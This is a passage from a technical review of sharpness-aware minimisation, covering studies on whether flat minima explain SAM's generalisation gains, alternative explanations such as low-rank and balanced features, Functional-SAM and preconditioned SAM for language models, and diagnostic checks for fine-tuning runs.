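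In this study an extremely flat layer is a warning sign, so the result doesn't support the idea that flatter is better. A layer can have almost no sharpness simply because the model's output hardly depends on it. The study also looked at mixing weights rather than SAM, and its detailed layer plots cover only four models, so it is at most a lead for further work.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose a different measure, based on how unevenly the curvature is spread. For a layer whose Hessian has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, Rényi sharpness is

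$$-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}(H)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where the order $\alpha$ sets how much weight the large eigenvalues get. The earlier bowl, with curvature 1 in each of a hundred directions, scores about −4.6. The ravine, with all its curvature in one direction, scores 0 and so counts as sharper.

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi sharpness on residual networks and a small vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. It correlated with the generalisation gap more strongly than the measures built on SAM, ASAM and the trace. They reported whichever order $\alpha$ gave the highest correlation, which biases the comparison in its favour, though they also searched 13 radii for the SAM and ASAM measures, and a rule based on the shape of the spectrum picked the right kind of order in 89% of cases. None of the correlation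 tests used a language model or fine-tuning.

Even a perfect correlation would not support the usual account of SAM, which aims to reduce how much the loss rises after a small move from a minimum. Multiplying every eigenvalue of the Hessian by 1,000 makes that rise a thousand times larger but leaves Rényi sharpness unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also built a training method on their measure. When they fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, it reached 89.58% accuracy, against 89.38% for SAM. But the method replaces the Hessian with squared gradients. For orders above 1, its perturbation points along the gradient, as SAM's does, and differs only in length, so the gain may have little to do with how even the eigenvalues are.

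### Flat solutions that fail

Theory, unlike correlations, can settle whether flatness is ever enough by itself. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer networks on a toy task. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They trained the networks on 100 examples and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which SAM with a batch size of one tends to lower.

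| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Adding bias terms, constants that shift when each unit switches on, is enough to break the link. With them, a network can give every training example its own unit, which responds to that example and nothing else. It fits the training data perfectly and outputs zero for everything new. Another network uses four units to compute the true rule. Wen and colleagues proved that both reach the lowest trace any perfect fit can have. At a perfect fit with squared error, the trace is

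$$\mathrm{tr}(H)=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the network's output. For this task $\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2$ cannot fall below $2\sqrt{31}$, and both networks attain that minimum, with a trace of about 22.3. In the experiment with bias terms, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but it did much worse on new examples.

The last row of the table is the hardest for the standard explanation to account for. A solution that only memorises is again among the flattest, yet SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Sharpness cannot explain this result, because the good and bad solutions are equally flat. The example shows only that this can happen, because the networks are tiny and trained from scratch on artificial data.

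Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, found a similar separation between flatness and generalisation in small transformers learning modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97 or 113). Such models often memorise the training examples first and learn the general rule much later, a delay known as grokking. Models trained with SAM alone became much flatter but went on memorising. Models trained with weight decay alone learned the general rule, and adding SAM to weight decay let them learn it in as little as a quarter of the epochs. Because SAM computes two gradients per step, this at best halves the computation.

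In Harwani's explanation, curvature affects whether training stays at a minimum, which is not the role people usually assume. Under SAM, a curvature of $\lambda$ acts like $\lambda(1+\gamma\lambda)$, where $\gamma$ grows with the radius. In the earlier example with a learning rate of 0.19 and a curvature of 10, gradient descent stays at the minimum because their product is 1.9, which is below 2. With $\gamma=0.01$, SAM's effective curvature is 11, so the product is 2.09 and SAM leaves the minimum. Weight decay favours the general solution because its weights are smaller, and SAM then speeds up the escape from the memorising one.

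*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), which also uses grokking, takes an opposing view. Penalising flatness delayed generalisation, so the paper describes flatness as potentially necessary. It also acknowledges that encouraging flatness brings no substantial improvement. The two positions are partly compatible, since flatness could be necessary without being sufficient. However, Harwani rejects the claim of necessity because sharp solutions often generalised in those experiments too.

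SAM may not reach a flat minimum. For convex losses, *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can converge to a minimum that isn't flat and generalises worse than the one gradient descent finds.

### Other explanations of SAM's effect

If flatness doesn't fully explain a gain, SAM must change something else about the model, perhaps the number of independent directions in a layer's internal features. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) counted the principal components (perpendicular directions of greatest variation) needed to cover 99% of the variation in a layer's features. In a layer halfway through a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the count was 412 after ordinary training and 346 after SAM.

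In a two-layer ReLU network, part of each SAM update lowers the input to every active unit. Units that the model doesn't need for the training data eventually switch off permanently. This differs from weight decay because the remaining weights grew as the SAM radius increased, instead of shrinking.

"Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features" tests whether SAM's gain comes from features that occupy fewer dimensions. It fine-tunes a pretrained vision transformer and BERT to match photographs with captions, and limits the rank directly by adding a narrow bottleneck at the last layer of each. With the bottleneck, retrieval error fell from 23.3% to 22.7% in one direction and rose from 22.2% to 22.9% in the other, whereas SAM lowered the two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 points. The low rank is therefore probably a side effect. Flatness needs the same kind of test, in which researchers produce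 it by other means and check whether the gain follows.

A better-supported candidate explanation is that sharpness-aware minimisation changes which features a model learns. Models trained the ordinary way tend to rely on the easiest feature that predicts the label and learn the others poorly. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) trained models on images with two useful features. They tested how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the model's last layer, using data in which the two features were no longer correlated.

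Two of the tests used a residual network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with four seeds per method. On photographs of faces, SAM lowered the error for the harder feature from 20.9% to 15.1% and for the easier one from 10.9% to 8.7%. Ordinary test error hardly changed, falling from 4.7% to 4.3%. On photographs of birds, the error for the easier feature fell from 11.7% to 7.8%. The error for the harder feature fell from 21.8% to 19.7%, a drop about the size of the variation between seeds.

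Springer and colleagues trace this to two effects of the ascent step. One is that it makes examples count more equally. With logistic loss, an example's influence on the gradient is $1/(1+e^{m})$, where the margin $m$ measures how strongly the model favours the correct label. Examples with margins of 0 and 4 have influences of 0.5 and 0.018, a ratio of 28. If the ascent step lowers both margins by 1, the ratio falls to about 15.

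The ascent step also slows the learning of features that the model already represents strongly. Each feature's gradient is proportional to its last-layer weight, and the ascent step reduces that weight most for the strongest features. This fits Moon and colleagues' finding that SAM relies on weaker features first. Neither account requires the final minimum to be flat. If balanced learning explains the gains, SAM should help most when a dataset contains an easy shortcut, which a user can often check.

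### How overconfidence lowers sharpness

A model can also become flatter in a way that is no use at all. In *Avoiding Spurious Sharpness Minimization Broadens Applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues show how this happens when SAM trains language models. To first order, SAM adds $H\hat\epsilon$ to the ordinary gradient. Let $z$ be the logits for one example, $J$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, $p$ the output probabilities and $r=p-y$ their error, as in the analysis of DPO. The gradient is then $g=J^\top r$, and the Hessian has two parts:

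$$H=\underbrace{J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right)J}_{\text{logit part}}+\underbrace{\sum_k r_k\,\nabla^2z_k}_{\text{functional part}} .$$

The logit part depends on how quickly the probabilities respond to the logits. With two possible outputs, every entry of the matrix in brackets is $p(1-p)$ or its negative, where $p$ is now the probability of one output. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 at $p=0.6$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. The model can therefore reduce this part of its sharpness by becoming more confident, whether its answer is right or wrong.

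Confidence in a wrong answer doesn't reduce the functional part, because that part scales with the error $r$. To reduce it, the model has to predict better or its logits have to vary more smoothly with the weights, and a user would want either change.

Singh and colleagues measured how much each part contributed to the extra gradient during training with AdamW. In vision transformers, the two parts soon made comparable contributions. In language models trained on web text, the logit part accounted for nearly all of the extra gradient after the first few steps. The two parts also tended to point in opposing directions, so reducing one could increase the other.

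### Functional-SAM and preconditioned SAM

The SAM gradient uses both the derivatives and the errors at the perturbed weights. Functional-SAM keeps the perturbed derivatives but takes the errors from the original weights:

$$g_{\text{SAM}}=J(w+\hat\epsilon)^\top r(w+\hat\epsilon),\qquad g_{\text{Functional}}=J(w+\hat\epsilon)^\top r(w).$$

In code, this means storing the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the first pass and backpropagating it through the perturbed network in the second. The change takes a few lines and adds no computation beyond SAM's.

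The two-weight network with output $ab$ and target 1 shows the difference. The same split applies to squared loss, even though it has no probabilities, with the error $r=ab-1$. At $a=2$, $b=1$, the ordinary gradient is $(1,2)$. With a radius of 0.1, SAM gives $(1.337,\,2.510)$, and most of the increase comes from the larger error at the perturbed weights. Functional-SAM gives $(1.089,\,2.045)$. Its change to the ordinary gradient is smaller and acts mostly on $a$, the larger weight, which moves the network towards the flat, balanced solution.

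Preconditioned SAM changes the perturbation instead, by applying AdamW's separate scaling for each weight to the ascent step too:

$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{pre}}=\rho\,M^{-1}\frac{g}{\|g\|},$$

where $M$ is a diagonal matrix built from the squared-gradient averages that AdamW already keeps. Gradients tend to line up with the steepest directions of the logit part, and the rescaling weakens that alignment. Because the perturbation no longer has length $\rho$, the usual radii don't carry over.

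Singh and colleagues combined the two changes and pretrained language models on C4, a large collection of web text. These are the results for a model with 24 million weights, not counting embeddings:

| Method | Loss on held-out text | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
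| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

Neither the largest eigenvalue nor the trace reliably predicts which model is better. SAM cut the largest eigenvalue by almost three quarters, and the model got slightly worse. Results differed between seeds only in about the fourth decimal place, so these gaps are not noise. The trace looks like a better guide here, since the best model has the lowest trace. But with 118 million weights, SAM had both the lowest eigenvalue and the lowest trace, and still had the highest loss (3.126, against 3.120 for AdamW and 3.096 for the combined method).

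The benefit of Functional-SAM is less clear than its advantage over SAM. All methods ran for the same number of steps, so AdamW used half as much computation. At 118 million weights, the combined method lowered the loss by 0.03 in the shorter runs, while training AdamW on roughly twice as much text lowered it by 0.16. Plain SAM did best at the smallest radius tried, 0.1, so a smaller radius might have done less harm. In the shorter runs with 1.2 billion weights, plain SAM was numerically unstable unless its radius was increased gradually, and even then it only matched AdamW.

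All of this evidence comes from pretraining, where the models saw each batch of text only once, so there was almost no overfitting for SAM to reduce. Singh and colleagues accept that SAM has worked in fine-tuning, and suggest this is because fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance. That may limit how far SAM can lower sharpness by inflating the logits, but it doesn't rule it out, because several passes over a small dataset can easily make a model overconfident. Functional-SAM is therefore reasonable to try if SAM lowers sharpness without improving the model, but there is no direct evidence yet that it helps in fine-tuning.

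### Checks for a fine-tuning run

Most of these checks can reuse the models from a fair trial. The full set also requires some extra evaluation and one additional kind of training run.

One check is to compare the worst-case rise in loss for the SAM and baseline models at the training radius, a smaller one and a larger one, using the same examples without augmentation. The comparison should also cover held-out examples and, if labels are available, examples from a different source. The search for the worst case should take several ascent steps rather than one. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that about 20 steps were usually enough with a method that adjusts its step size automatically.

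The average rise in loss under random noise is also useful. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts how well a fine-tuning run will turn out, averages the rise over several draws of Gaussian noise because estimates of the Hessian's trace are unstable and take too much compute for large language models. The noise has to be much longer than SAM's perturbation. For the 24-million-weight AdamW model above, curvature along the worst direction would raise the loss by about 0.05 at a radius of 0.1, while random noise of the same length would raise it by about 0.000001. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 on each weight, or a total length of about 24, would raise it by a measurable 0.06.

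To test whether logit scale explains a difference in flatness, researchers can first record accuracy, average confidence and calibration error for each model. They can then divide one model's logits by a constant, chosen so that both models have the same average confidence on held-out data, and measure sharpness again. This leaves every predicted answer unchanged. If SAM's model is no longer flatter, the difference came from the scale of its logits.

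One can also measure the logit part directly on a few batches. The logit part is $J(w)^\top r(w+\hat\epsilon)-g$ and the functional part is $J(w+\hat\epsilon)^\top r(w)-g$, so the test is to compute both and compare their lengths.

**A random perturbation in training.** This control replaces SAM's ascent step with a random move of the same length and keeps everything else the same. If it does as well as SAM, the uphill direction isn't responsible for the gain. In a large model, however, a random move of that length barely changes the gradient, so the control is expected to do worse than SAM, and that result is only weak evidence about flatness. A second control should use noise large enough to raise the loss by as much as SAM's ascent step does. This second control is worth running because, in the adapter experiments, simple noise on the full weights did about as well as SAM on the adapter.

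| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| SAM scores higher and stays flatter after matching confidence | Flatness remains a possible explanation |
| SAM scores higher but isn't flatter | Something else explains the gain, perhaps better-balanced features |
| SAM is flatter but scores no higher | Flattening, as measured, doesn't help on this task |
| SAM is flatter only before matching confidence | SAM mainly changed the scale of the logits, so Functional-SAM is worth trying |
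| SAM is flatter on training data but not on shifted data | The measured flatness gives no reason to expect robustness to that shift |
| Noise that raises the loss equally scores as well as SAM | The search for an uphill direction is unnecessary, and so is the second gradient |

Even the first result doesn't rule out another cause. Weight averaging is a further test because it can flatten a model without an ascent step. If the averaged model is as flat as SAM's but scores lower, flatness alone doesn't explain SAM's gain. Published results for language tasks hint at this, but the flatter minima and the lack of a gain were reported in different studies.

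Comparing sharpness with scores across seeds needs many more runs than most people have. With ten models trained using the same recipe, Kendall's $\tau$ has a standard error of about 0.25, so only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would be distinguishable from chance.
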